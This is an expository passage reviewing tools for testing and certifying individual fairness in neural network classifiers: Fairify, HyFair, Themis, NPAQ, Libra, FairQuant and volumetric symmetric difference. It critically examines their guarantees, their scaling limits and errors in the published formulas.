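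HyFair found more counterexamples than Fairify on 17 of the 20 Fairify networks tested, and was usually much faster. On one census network, it took half a second on average to find the first counterexample, compared with 81.5 seconds for Fairify. The highest k was about 16 to 20 for the census networks and 6 to 9 for the bank networks. It reached 20 for several census networks, so changing only the protected attributes could move a person's score from the bottom band to the top.

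Such extreme cases were rare even where discrimination was common. In one census network, the search found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs, about four of which had that network's maximum k of 19. Retraining on the discriminatory inputs often reduced their number but raised the highest k, so an auditor who looked only at the count could miss that the worst case had become more severe.

HyFair's certificates warrant more caution than its counterexamples. They allow scores to differ by up to 0.05, so a certified network can still produce different decisions, for example from scores of 0.49 and 0.51 when the threshold is 0.50. Akash and colleagues also describe two bank networks as certified because HyFair found no counterexample in them, but in their own comparison Fairify found counterexamples in both. Biswas and Rajan had already reported counterexamples in 62 regions of one of these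 networks. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on the search's time limit and starting point, and a search that stops early without finding a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

### Building the property in, or repairing it afterwards

Since trained networks nearly always fail, some researchers try to produce networks that pass. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with an untrained network. Its weights are close to zero, so the protected attribute has almost no influence on its output, and Fairify can certify the whole domain. On the census data, Fairify certified all 16,000 regions in 38 minutes. This starting network was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000.

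Training must then improve accuracy without adding disagreements. Zhang and Sun randomly replace some people's protected attributes with other values during training. They choose the replacement probability so that the updates that would make the network sensitive to the attribute cancel out on average.

On test data from six datasets, changing the protected attribute never changed the trained networks' decisions. With ordinary training, changing gender changed the prediction for about 74% of people in a dataset of law students. Average accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 80.2%, but on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%.

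The theory behind this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The main theorem is that the updated network is "expected to be individually fair", which is a statement about the average over random replacements. A particular training run could still produce a few disagreements that tests on a few thousand people might not reveal. An auditor who wanted a proof for the finished network would still need to run a solver on it, although Zhang and Sun say their method makes verification after training unnecessary.

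In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained network that discriminates. They choose 100 people's records from the training data and, for each person, compute bounds on the second-last layer's output across all values of the protected attribute. They adjust the earlier layers to narrow these bounds. A solver then finds the smallest change to the last layer that keeps each person's final output on one side of the threshold everywhere within their bounds.

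The resulting proof covers those 100 people and their counterparts in other groups. Ma and colleagues measured the improvement for everyone else. Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the average share of discriminatory inputs fell from 10.56% to 0.43% in the full datasets, and from 4.79% to 0.33% among 100,000 random valid inputs. A repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points.

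The bound |gap| ≤ Q(Δ) turns these averages into limits on the gap for populations that resemble the dataset. If two groups both had the dataset's mix of other features, and 0.43% of that mix lay in Δ, the gap between them could be at most 0.0043. This is a very good result if the auditor knows that the real applicants resemble the dataset. Without that knowledge, the auditor can't rule out a much larger gap, because Δ is not empty and some population shared by both groups produces a gap of 1.

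### The size of model these methods can handle

Solver-based checks of trained networks are still limited to small ones. In 2025, Akash and colleagues found counterexamples much faster than Biswas and Rajan had in 2022, but they tested networks in the same range of 10 to 318 neurons. Vidal and Ferry report that the best solvers for mixed-integer linear programs are between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, but they still regard scale as an important challenge.

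Training and repair may scale better because neither requires a search of the whole domain for a finished network. Zhang and Sun trained a network with about 8.4 million parameters, which reached 84.9% accuracy on the census data, but the solver proofs they report are for the untrained versions of much smaller networks, with 124 hidden neurons each. In Ma and colleagues' method, the number of whole-number variables depends on how many people the repair covers, not on the network's size. They therefore expect it to work on larger models, but the networks they repaired came from the work on Fairify and FairQuant.

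All these models take tables of features, as many credit and hiring models do. Biswas and Rajan note that images and text would require a different approach.

### When the protected attribute is not an input

Developers can get an empty disagreement set much more easily by leaving the protected attribute out of the model. The two copies in the solver's query then receive identical inputs and must give identical outputs, so the proof is immediate and the auditor learns nothing new from it.

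Suppose the two-threshold lender replaces group membership in its model with the applicant's first language. If everyone in A has one first language and everyone in B has another, every applicant gets the same decision as before, yet the new model passes the test. A model that discriminates in the same way can therefore pass or fail, depending on which features the developer labels as protected.

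An auditor can treat first language as protected too, since the query works for any feature. But the auditor needs outside knowledge of the population to choose the right features.

*Relaxed queries* address this more generally by letting the two applicants differ slightly, or completely, in some unprotected features as well. One of Biswas and Rajan's queries tests whether a network treats people of different races alike "irrespective of their marital status". A model that passed could not use marital status as a substitute for race.

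It could not use marital status for anything else either. The same is true of numerical features, even when the query allows only a small difference. Suppose the auditor allows incomes to differ by 1 thousand. An applicant from A who earns 30 thousand must then get the same answer as one from B who earns 31, who must get the same answer as one from A who earns 32, and so on up to 100. Income therefore cannot affect the answer. The blind rule fails because it refuses an applicant from A who earns 49.5 and approves one from B who earns 50.5.

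Unsurprisingly, then, every relaxed query that Biswas and Rajan could settle ended in a counterexample. Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by enforcing the relaxed rule only around 100 people they chose, so the repaired networks can still use the relaxed features elsewhere. In six relaxed settings, their repairs reduced the average share of discriminatory inputs in the data from 6.68% to 0.52%.

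### Counterexamples that describe nobody

The people in a solver's counterexamples need not be realistic. The counterexample that Fairify found in 21 seconds was a pair of 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week and, according to Biswas and Rajan, differed only in race. Such people might exist, but a lender may rarely see one. Akash and colleagues admit that their method can produce "unrealistic or imaginary" people, for example by changing a husband's sex but leaving his recorded relationship as "husband".

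Because the domain includes impossible people, a counterexample is weaker evidence, since the pair it describes may be unrealistic. A certificate that no pair in the whole domain gets different answers still holds for every realistic pair, though including impossible people makes it harder to prove.

The usual remedy is to add constraints that remove impossible inputs. Akash and colleagues use simple rules, such as one that prevents an input from listing a married woman as a husband. They suggest that generative models could make the inputs more realistic, but training those models requires data about real people, which the auditor lacks. Biswas and Rajan let the user limit a query to a chosen group, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. Such queries, including one about people with bachelor's degrees or doctorates, still produced no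 certificate for any of their 25 networks.

Constraints can also hide discrimination. If they require every husband to be a man and every wife to be a woman, a husband has no valid female counterpart with the same recorded relationship. A model could then approve all husbands and refuse all wives, and a query about sex would not detect it. To catch this, the auditor has to tell the solver to compare husbands with wives. This is easy when the pair of categories is obvious, but much harder for features that are only statistically related to the protected attribute.

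Even well-chosen constraints exclude only people who could not exist. An 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week satisfies every reasonable constraint and counts as much toward the fairness result as a 40-year-old with an ordinary job.

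## Giving every input equal weight by sampling and counting

One counterexample proves that a model's disagreement set is not empty, but trained networks almost always have one, so the test rarely separates a bad model from a slightly flawed one. To compare such models, an auditor needs the size of the set. That requires a *measure*, a rule for how much each input counts. Without data, the usual choice is *equal weighting*, which treats every input in the domain as equally likely. With Δ as the disagreement set, and leaving group membership out of the input as before,

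share affected = number of inputs in Δ / number of inputs in the domain

For a continuous feature such as income, the share is calculated from lengths instead of counts. The two-threshold lender's Δ runs from 40 to 50 thousand on a scale from 0 to 100 thousand, so its share is 10%. Unlike the worst-case gap, the share can be used to rank models. It is 80% for thresholds of 10 and 90 thousand, 1% for thresholds of 49 and 50 thousand, and zero for the blind rule.

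### The two scores in Themis

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a testing program that estimates such shares with black-box access. The user supplies the software to test, a confidence level, an acceptable error and an *input schema*, which lists every feature and its allowed values. The definitions assume that each feature has a fixed list of categories, so the user must sort numerical features into bins, such as ages under and over 40. Themis does not need true outcomes, because it only compares the software's outputs with one another.

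The first score is the *group discrimination score*. Let p_g be the share of all valid inputs belonging to group g that the model approves. Then

group score = largest p_g − smallest p_g

With two groups, this is the size of the demographic parity gap in a population where every input is equally common. With more groups, it compares only those with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions.

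The second is the *causal discrimination score*, the share of inputs for which changing only the protected attribute can change the decision. This is the share of the domain that lies in Δ.

The two-threshold lender has acceptance rates of 60% and 50%, and both its scores are 0.10. If it also favoured B at incomes between 80 and 90 thousand, as in the earlier example, the group score would be zero and the causal score 0.20. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score never exceeds the causal score. For two groups, this is the earlier bound |gap| ≤ Q(Δ), with equal weights as Q. Any model that does not receive the protected attribute, including the blind rule, gets zero on both scores, because equal weighting gives every group the same incomes and so removes the effect of proxies.

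### How many queries an estimate takes

To estimate an acceptance rate, Themis fixes the protected attribute at one value, draws the other features at random and records the model's answer. After r queries with a proportion p of approvals, it stops if

z × √(p(1 − p)/r) < ε

Here ε is the acceptable error, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). Themis then repeats the process for the next group. For the causal score, it draws a complete random input and tries the other values of the protected attribute until the decision changes or no values are left. It stores every answer for reuse.

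The auditor needs at most 1.96² × 0.25/ε² queries to estimate one rate, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. That is 385 queries for an error of 0.05 and 9,604 for 0.01. If the acceptance rate is about 10%, 139 queries are enough for an error of 0.05.

The number of features does not appear in the formula because each query returns a yes or a no, and the uncertainty in the average depends only on the proportion of yeses and the number of queries. A domain with 20 features of 10 values each has 10²⁰ inputs, far too many to try, but 385 random inputs estimate its acceptance rate as well as they would in a domain with three features. Similarly, an opinion poll needs about the same sample size for a large country as for a city.

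Estimating the gap between two groups' rates takes more queries than estimating one rate equally precisely, because the gap combines the errors of two estimates. If each rate is within 0.05, the gap is within about 0.07 at the same confidence. Estimating the gap to within 0.05 can take 769 queries per group.

Sampling can also miss rare disagreements. If 385 random inputs reveal none, the true share could still be almost 0.8%, at 95% confidence. The stopping formula doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it gives an error of zero whenever p is zero. Themis applies the formula only after a minimum number of queries, which only partly solves the problem.

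### Searching for combinations of features

Themis can also search for every combination of features whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Thirteen features have 8,191 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

Themis shortens its search by using the fact that adding a feature to a combination never lowers either score. If changing gender alone changes a decision, that input still counts when the tester may change race as well. For the group score, suppose women have the highest acceptance rate. Splitting them by race produces subgroups whose rates average to the women's rate, so at least one subgroup has a rate at least as high. The same argument applies to the lowest rate. Once the score for gender exceeds the threshold, Themis can therefore skip every larger combination that includes gender.

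Galhotra and colleagues measured how much *pruning* reduces the number of tests, using a threshold of 75%, 99% confidence and an error of 0.05. For the group score, it cut one model's test suite from 6.1 million tests to 461, but another's only from 7.7 million to 6.6 million. The average reduction was 2,849-fold, though a few extreme cases dominate that figure, and the geometric mean was 151-fold. Pruning helps most when small combinations already exceed the threshold, so the models that discriminate least need the most tests.

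### Results on 20 systems

The evaluation covered 20 trained models, built with eight algorithms on the Adult census data and German Credit. Twelve came from research on avoiding discrimination by race or gender, and eight were ordinary classifiers. Some of the largest scores belonged to models from the first group:

| Model (census data) | Attribute tested | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
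| Decision tree designed to be fair by gender | Gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| The same tree | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes model designed to be fair by race | Gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

The tree almost achieved equal acceptance rates for women and men, but only because disagreements in opposite directions cancelled out. It also discriminated heavily by race, which its designers had not tried to prevent. Apart from logistic regression, the ordinary models all scored below 1% for both attributes.

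The naive Bayes model's group score is slightly higher than its causal score. The theorem rules this out for exact values, so the likely cause is sampling error. In another model, the group score was higher than the causal score by 1.7 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The paper's best-known result is that software discriminated against as much as 98% of an input subdomain. The abstract attributes this to techniques for removing discrimination, but in the detailed results the 98.1% figure is for an ordinary classifier when country and race are changed together. The highest figure for a model designed to be fair was 77.2%, when gender, marital status and race were changed together.

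The classifier that scored 98.1% had a causal score of only 0.05% for race alone. The two scores can differ this much because an input counts if *any* combination of values for the chosen features changes the decision. For example, a model might refuse people of one race from one country and approve everybody else. Its causal score for country and race together is 100%, because changing those two features can move anyone into or out of the refused group. If there are 40 countries, its score for race alone is 2.5%. A high score for several features together therefore doesn't mean that the model treats most people badly. Galhotra and colleagues describe their scores as percentages of individuals, but Themis generated the inputs from the schema, so the scores are percentages of possible inputs.

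### Apparent discrimination

In 2016, Amazon's software excluded minority neighbourhoods in several American cities from free same-day delivery, although it did not explicitly consider race. A test that gives every combination of race and neighbourhood equal weight would miss this racial disparity, because it arose from people of different races living in different neighbourhoods.

Galhotra and colleagues call either score *apparent discrimination* when the tester computes it on only part of the domain, such as a bank's own customers. Themis can compute apparent scores if the user supplies a set of test inputs or an *operational profile*, which describes how often different inputs occur in use. For the two-threshold lender, the group score is 0.10 in A's favour over the full domain, but the apparent group score is 0.20 in B's favour in the population where B is richer.

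For disparate impact, the apparent group score is the one that matters, because it is the demographic parity gap among the people who apply. The word "apparent" is misleading here, since it suggests that the full-domain score is the real one. Themis gives no confidence level for the apparent score because its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the profile. The evaluation did not test the apparent-score feature.

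### Counting inputs with a logic solver

Random sampling might miss a disagreement set that occupies a millionth of the domain. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduces NPAQ, a tool that counts the inputs in such a set without trying them one by one. It works on *binarized* networks, whose hidden layers use only the weights +1 and −1 and whose hidden neurons have only two possible outputs. Each neuron is therefore equivalent to a simple condition, such as "at least two of these three signals are on".

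NPAQ combines these conditions with the fairness question to form one logical formula. Each solution of the formula corresponds to an input whose decision changes with the protected attribute. For the census data, an input consists of 66 bits, so there are up to 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, inputs to consider. NPAQ uses random hash functions to divide the solutions into many small buckets of roughly equal size. A solver lists the solutions in one bucket, and NPAQ multiplies their number by the number of buckets. This is *approximate model counting* ("model" here is the logicians' word for a solution), and its guarantee is

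true count / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count, with probability at least 1 − δ

Baluta and colleagues normally set ε to 0.8 and δ to 0.2. At those settings, an estimate of 20% guarantees only that the true share is between about 11% and 36%, with 80% probability.

In tests on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, using census data and images of digits, NPAQ produced estimates for 97.1% of 1,056 questions within 24 hours each. In four census networks, changing marital status, gender or race changed the predicted income band for about 19% of inputs on average. NPAQ also counts increases and decreases in the prediction separately. In one network, changing "female" to "male" raised the prediction for 9.13% of inputs and lowered it for 2.07%, a gap of about 7 percentage points in men's favour when every input has equal weight. In another, the figures were 5.84% and 10.19%, which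 favours women.

The two ranges overlap for the second network, so the formal guarantee doesn't establish the direction there, but the estimates were probably much more accurate than the guarantee requires. NPAQ computed the shares for "higher", "lower" and "unchanged" separately, and for gender they added up to between 99.9% and 101.5% in all four networks, close to the 100% they should total. Reducing ε to 0.1 barely changed the counts, but one question about gender then took 3.2 hours instead of 16 minutes.

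Sampling is the better method when disagreements are common. If 20% of pairs of inputs disagree, 385 random pairs are enough to estimate that share to within 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, usually in seconds. If only one pair in a million disagrees, estimating the share to within a tenth of its value would take nearly 400 million pairs. NPAQ's running time did not depend much on the number of solutions, so counting is worth the computing time when disagreements are rare.

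### Mapping the affected regions

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) also located the disagreements. Its tool, Libra, handles networks with ordinary weights and uses *static analysis*, which determines what a program can do without running it on particular inputs.

Libra first analyzes the network forwards, cutting the domain into boxes along the unprotected features and calculating which neurons must be on or off in each box. If only one decision is possible in a box, the box contains no disagreements. If only a few neurons remain uncertain, Libra keeps the box for closer analysis. Otherwise it cuts the box again. It sets aside boxes that reach a minimum size with too many neurons still uncertain.

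Libra then works backwards from each decision to find the exact region of inputs that leads to it. It drops the protected attribute from the "yes" and "no" regions and checks where they overlap. Suppose a lender refuses people over 60 who ask to borrow more than 10,000 euros and approves everyone else. Without age, the "no" region is all amounts above 10,000 and the "yes" region is all amounts, so the overlap is everything above 10,000.

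In a small worked example, the network's inputs are age and loan amount, both scaled from 0 to 1. Libra found that the decision depended on age for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75, or 21% of the domain. It excluded amounts above 0.75, so it is unknown whether the decision depends on age in that quarter of the domain.

Libra finds the regions exactly but estimates the percentages by measuring the box around each region. A triangular region, for example, fills only half of its box, so the estimate would be twice the true size.

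Urban and colleagues tested whether the measure responds to discrimination by adding some to the German Credit dataset. They first altered the dataset so that age made no difference to the outcomes, then made a second version in which they randomly gave bad credit ratings to some people aged 60 or over who wanted more than 1,000 euros. They trained eight networks on each version. For loans above 1,000 euros, the median affected share of the domain was about 7% for networks trained on the first version and 23% for those trained on the second. The first figure is above zero, so training had introduced some dependence on age that was not in the data.

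For loans of up to 1,000 euros, the medians were 0.19% and 0.45%. Most of that contrast arises because the percentages are shares of the whole domain, and these loans make up only 4% of it. As shares of the small-loan inputs alone, the medians are about 5% and 11%.

These networks had only 20 hidden neurons each, and some analyses still took many hours. On the census data, Libra covered the whole domain for a network with 10 hidden neurons but only about half of it for one with 45. With 1,280 neurons, it reached its 13-hour limit without a result for the whole domain. But it took only about seven minutes to cover 99.9% of a narrow slice containing single, white, blue-collar workers in the private sector aged up to about 53. Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the region matters more than the size of the network. An auditor interested in a specific group may therefore get a proof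 about a network far too large to analyse as a whole.

### Proven limits on the share

*FairQuant* gives limits on the affected share that are certain, with no margin of error or confidence level. For each region of the domain, it calculates the lowest and highest scores the network could give to members of each group. If all possible scores for both groups are on the same side of the threshold, the tool certifies the region. If all of one group's scores are above the threshold and all of the other's are below, every input in the region is a disagreement. Otherwise, the tool splits the region along the feature that most influences the score and tries again.

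The paper illustrates this with a hiring network that uses an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. There are 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs whose members differ only in gender. For the whole domain, the calculated scores run from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include the threshold of zero, so the result is undecided. Among applicants with interview scores of 4 or 5, both ranges are entirely positive, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. A further split certifies the six pairs with an interview score of 3.

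At that point 60% of the domain is certified, so the affected share is at most 40%. In general,

share proved affected ≤ true share affected ≤ 1 − share certified

This network is small enough to check by hand. The decision depends on gender in six of the 12 remaining pairs, always in the woman's favour, so the true share is 20%.

In larger domains, the tool has to limit how many times it splits a region. With a maximum depth of 20 splits, for example, the smallest regions are about a millionth of the domain. Before reaching that limit, the tool also starts testing up to 10 random inputs in each undecided region. If it finds a disagreement, it stops splitting that region and leaves it undecided. The undecided share can therefore include many regions where the tool has already found a disagreement.

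The paper reports that *FairQuant* often finished in seconds on networks where Fairify ran for 30 minutes and certified little or nothing. Fairify needs only one counterexample to reject a model, so *FairQuant*'s advantage is that it measures how much of the domain is free of disagreements.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | Cost or size in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
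| Sampling (Galhotra and colleagues) | Queries only | Within a chosen error, at a chosen confidence | At most 385 queries per rate for an error of 0.05 |
| Model counting (Baluta and colleagues) | Weights of a binarized network | Within a chosen factor, with a chosen probability | Up to 51,410 parameters; minutes to more than a day per question |
| Static analysis (Urban and colleagues) | Weights | Exact regions where the analysis finishes, with an estimated total size | Whole domain for 10 to 20 hidden neurons, narrow slices for 1,280 |
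| Interval bounds (*FairQuant*) | Weights | Certain upper and lower limits | Often seconds per network |

An outside auditor who can only submit queries has to use sampling. It is also the only one of these methods for which the work required does not depend on the model's internals. An auditor with the weights should probably start with sampling too. If disagreements are common, a few hundred queries will measure them well enough for most purposes. The other methods become useful when sampling finds no disagreements and the auditor wants to prove that very few exist or locate them.

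All four methods can in principle use unequal weights. Themis accepts an operational profile, and Libra accepts a probability distribution over the inputs. Baluta and colleagues leave weighted counting to future work, and *FairQuant* describes unequal weights as an easy extension. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. In Libra's worked example, the decision depends on age for 21% of the domain, but it would depend on age for half of all applicants if half of them asked for loans in the affected range.

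## Comparing acceptance regions by volume

In Libra's worked example, the affected share of the domain was the length of an interval of loan amounts. With two unprotected features it would be an area, and with three or more a volume. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) turns this volume into a fairness measure for auditors who have a neural network but don't know how common each input is. It also defines two measures for auditors who do know, and calculates all three for the same networks, so readers can use the results to check how well the volume-based measure substitutes for one based on the population.

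### Volumetric symmetric difference

The symmetric difference of two sets contains everything that belongs to exactly one of them. For the acceptance regions R_A and R_B, this is the disagreement set Δ. The *volumetric symmetric difference* (VSD) is its volume:

VSD = volume of R_A outside R_B + volume of R_B outside R_A

An equivalent form is easier to compute:

VSD = volume of R_A + volume of R_B − 2 × volume of their overlap

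For the two-threshold lender, the acceptance regions have lengths of 60 and 50 and their overlap has a length of 50, so the VSD is 60 + 50 − 2 × 50 = 10. This is the length of the band from 40 to 50, a tenth of the domain. The blind rule has a VSD of zero.

As in Libra, both regions leave out the protected attribute, because otherwise they could never overlap.

A raw volume depends on the units, so Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues rescale every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1. VSD is then the share of the domain affected, which is 0.10 for the lender. With two groups, it equals the causal discrimination score of Galhotra and colleagues. The new part is that Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues calculate it from the exact shapes of the regions instead of a random sample.

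A disagreement adds to the VSD only if it covers a region with nonzero volume. If income is continuous, the model that refuses only members of B who earn exactly 37 thousand has a VSD of zero, even though its worst-case gap is 1.

### Weighted symmetric difference

The *weighted symmetric difference* (WSD) covers the same two parts of Δ but weights each by a group's population:

WSD = P_A(R_A outside R_B) + P_B(R_B outside R_A)

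The first term is the share of A's members whom the model approves but would refuse if they belonged to B. The second is the same with A and B swapped. If both groups were spread evenly over the domain, WSD would equal VSD.

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues build WSD from a quantity they call *advantage*, and their formula for it contains a slip. As printed, it is

advantage of A over B = P_A(R_A) − P_B(overlap of R_A and R_B)

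The last term should use A's population, because the aim is to find members of A who would lose their approval. Suppose the lender approves 50% of A, and B is richer, with 70% of its members earning 50 thousand or more compared with 40% of A. The printed formula gives A an advantage of 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20, although no member of A would do better under B's rule. The correct figure is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. For B's advantage over A, the printed formula gives 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, but the correct figure is zero.

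The two advantages add up to 0.10 in both versions. Each advantage contains a term that belongs in the other, so the errors always cancel and WSD is unaffected. But an auditor who reported the advantages separately could name the wrong group as favoured.

WSD also has a weakness unrelated to cancellation. It counts only the people who would lose an approval if their group changed and leaves out those who would gain one, although the paper's introduction describes it as the percentage of each population whose label would change with their group. If everyone in A earns 60 thousand and everyone in B earns 45 thousand, the two-threshold lender refuses every member of B but would approve all of them if they belonged to A. WSD is still zero, because nobody in A earns between 40 and 50 thousand and nobody in B would lose an approval under A's rule.

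An auditor can find the missing people by calculating WSD for refusals as well as approvals. In this example, WSD for refusals is 1. VSD is the same for both, because two approval regions differ exactly where the corresponding refusal regions do.

### Net preference

VSD and WSD measure disparate treatment. For disparate impact, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues propose *net preference*, and here the printed formula and the description are two different measures:

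as printed: P_A(R_A) − P_B(R_B)

as described: P_A(R_A) − P_B(R_A)

In each case the auditor repeats the calculation with the groups swapped and takes the larger absolute value. The printed version is the ordinary demographic parity gap. Swapping the groups only changes its sign, so the two absolute values are equal. The described version applies A's acceptance region to both populations, then B's, so it measures only the part of the gap that comes from proxies.

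The lender's two-threshold rule gives these figures in the three populations used earlier:

| Population | VSD | WSD | Net preference as printed | Net preference as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B richer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| A richer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

VSD can't change between populations, but WSD stays the same here only because a tenth of group A earns between 40 and 50 thousand in all three of them.

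Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues present net preference as an improvement on an older measure of disparate impact because it isolates the disparity that comes from apparently neutral criteria. Only the version they describe does that, and their results suggest that they computed the printed version instead. In seven of the eight networks they trained on COMPAS without any fairness adjustment, net preference is larger than WSD by 0.22 to 0.23, while WSD varies from 0.11 to 0.20. A parity gap would behave like this if the effect of proxies were stable and the effect of unequal treatment varied, but there is no reason for a measure of proxies alone to rise in step with unequal treatment.

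### From the network's weights to a list of polytopes

To find R_A, the method fixes the protected attribute at A's value and passes the whole set of remaining inputs through the network at once. It represents the set as a *star set*. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, which describes a verification tool built on the same idea, define a star set as all points of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_m v_m

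where c is a fixed centre, each v is a fixed direction, and the α's can take any values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

For example, incomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1 form the star set x = 0.5 + 0.5α, with α between −1 and 1. If a neuron first computes x − 0.4, the results form the set 0.1 + 0.5α. This step moves the centre from 0.5 to 0.1 but doesn't change the limits on α.

The neuron then outputs its value if it is positive and zero otherwise. The value is zero at α = −0.2, so the method splits the set there. The output is still 0.1 + 0.5α when α is at least −0.2, and it is 0 when α is lower. Since the inequalities always refer to the same α, the method can translate them back into inputs at any stage. Here, α ≥ −0.2 means incomes of 40 thousand or more.

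After the last layer, the method adds a final inequality to each piece, requiring the network's score to be on the "yes" side of the threshold. The remaining pieces are *polytopes*, regions with flat faces, such as polygons in two dimensions. Together they make up R_A exactly. The method then does the same for B.

The next step is to find the overlap. A polytope is defined by a set of linear inequalities, so the intersection of two polytopes is defined by both sets combined. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear conditions, determines whether any point satisfies them all. The method repeats this check for every pair of one polytope from A's list and one from B's, which makes a million pairs if each list has 1,000 polytopes.

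Finally, the program QHull computes the volume of each polytope from its corners. The pieces of a region don't overlap, so their volumes add up to the region's volume, and VSD follows from the formula above.

WSD and net preference require the probability of each polytope. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues found direct integration too slow in more than two dimensions, so they divide the domain into an evenly spaced grid and multiply the volume of each polytope within each cell by the probability density there. This treats the density as constant within a cell, which they call "a small cost in precision", but they give no bound on the error. The provable fairness in their title therefore describes VSD better than the two weighted measures.

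### Limits on size and access

The grid grows quickly with the number of features, reaching 10¹¹ cells for 11 continuous features with 10 bins each. VSD needs the corners of every polytope instead of a grid, but even a simple box in 11 dimensions has 2,048 corners. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues suggest a faster algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of corners, though it wouldn't reduce that number.

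Categorical features cause a similar problem because the method analyses the network separately for every combination of categories, so 11 features with 10 options each would require 10¹¹ analyses. The number of polytopes can also double with each neuron, the same growth that slows down solvers, though the actual number is usually far smaller.

These limits probably explain why the paper lists three datasets but reports results for only two. The paper's version of COMPAS has two continuous and two categorical features, and the Adult census data has three and five. The dataset without results, HEALTH, contains patients' medical histories and has 11 of each, the same numbers as in the two examples of 10¹¹.

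The paper also states that verification "requires only black box access to the trained model", and Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2023) repeat the claim in a workshop paper also called *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models Using Formal Verification*. The claim is wrong in the usual sense of "black box", because the method has to apply every layer's weights to the star sets and follow what each neuron does, which is impossible with only inputs and outputs. The phrase seems to mean that the auditor doesn't need training or test data, which is true for VSD. An auditor limited to queries could still estimate VSD by sampling, as Themis does, but would get a margin of error instead of a proof.

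### The 16 trials

The networks in the experiment were small, with three or four hidden layers of eight neurons each. On COMPAS, they predicted whether the commercial COMPAS software had given a defendant a risk score above or below 5. On the Adult data, they predicted income, as in the studies above. The protected attribute in both datasets was race, simplified to White or African American.

Each trial compared four networks trained in different ways:

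- on the original data;
- on data in which the race column had been randomly shuffled;
- after repeatedly removing the records for which changing race changed the network's prediction;
- after repeatedly adding copies of those records with the race changed and the label kept.

Four trials for each combination of dataset and network size make 16 trials and 64 networks. These are the averages for the smaller networks:

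| Dataset and measure | Original data | Race shuffled | Records removed | Records added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, VSD | 0.089 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| COMPAS, WSD | 0.154 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.023 |
| COMPAS, net preference | 0.381 | 0.216 | 0.295 | 0.089 |
| Adult, VSD | 0.293 | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.122 |
| Adult, WSD | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Adult, net preference | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.030 |

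Four of the net preference figures above differ from the averages printed in the paper. For the networks trained after removing or adding records, the printed net preference averages repeat the WSD averages, so the figures above are recalculated from the individual trials. The largest correction is for removing records on COMPAS, which lowered net preference from 0.381 to 0.295. The printed average is 0.099.

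All three fairness methods lowered the average of every measure. Shuffling race greatly reduced WSD on COMPAS but left more than half of the net preference, which is expected if other features still carry information about race. Adding records reduced both WSD and the net preference. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues conclude that networks trained this way rely much less on proxies. That is plausible even if they computed the parity gap, because a large effect from proxies would normally be visible in the gap when so little unequal treatment remains.

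Another possible explanation is that the network gives nearly everyone the same answer, which would also result in a low score on all three measures. The paper doesn't report acceptance rates, and its measure of accuracy, AUC, wouldn't show whether this happened. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends on how the network ranks people, not on how many it accepts.

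The abstract reports an average reduction in unfairness of 65.4%, with a loss of less than 1% in AUC, while the caption of the results table gives the reduction as 65.1%. The reductions in WSD average about 63% across the three methods, both datasets and both network sizes.

### Does volume predict the weighted measure?

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues call VSD "a suitable proxy" for WSD when the population is unknown. Their main evidence is that the network with the lowest VSD also had the lowest WSD in 11 of the 16 trials. Picking one of the four networks at random would match in four trials on average. The network trained on the original data never had the lowest score on either measure, so a fairer comparison is a random pick from the other three, which would match in about five.

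VSD identified the network with the lowest WSD in seven of eight trials on COMPAS but only four of eight on the Adult data. Picking at random among three networks would succeed in at least four of eight trials about a quarter of the time.

The count of winners is a strict test, however, because it ignores how close the networks' scores were. Each trial has six pairs of networks, so each dataset provides 48 pairs. VSD put the two networks in the same order as WSD in 47 pairs on COMPAS and 40 on the Adult data. Of the other eight Adult pairs, six were in the opposite order and two were tied on one of the measures. When VSD picked the wrong winner, that network's WSD was at most 0.016 above the lowest. So in these trials, VSD was a fairly good way to compare networks trained on the same data for the same task.

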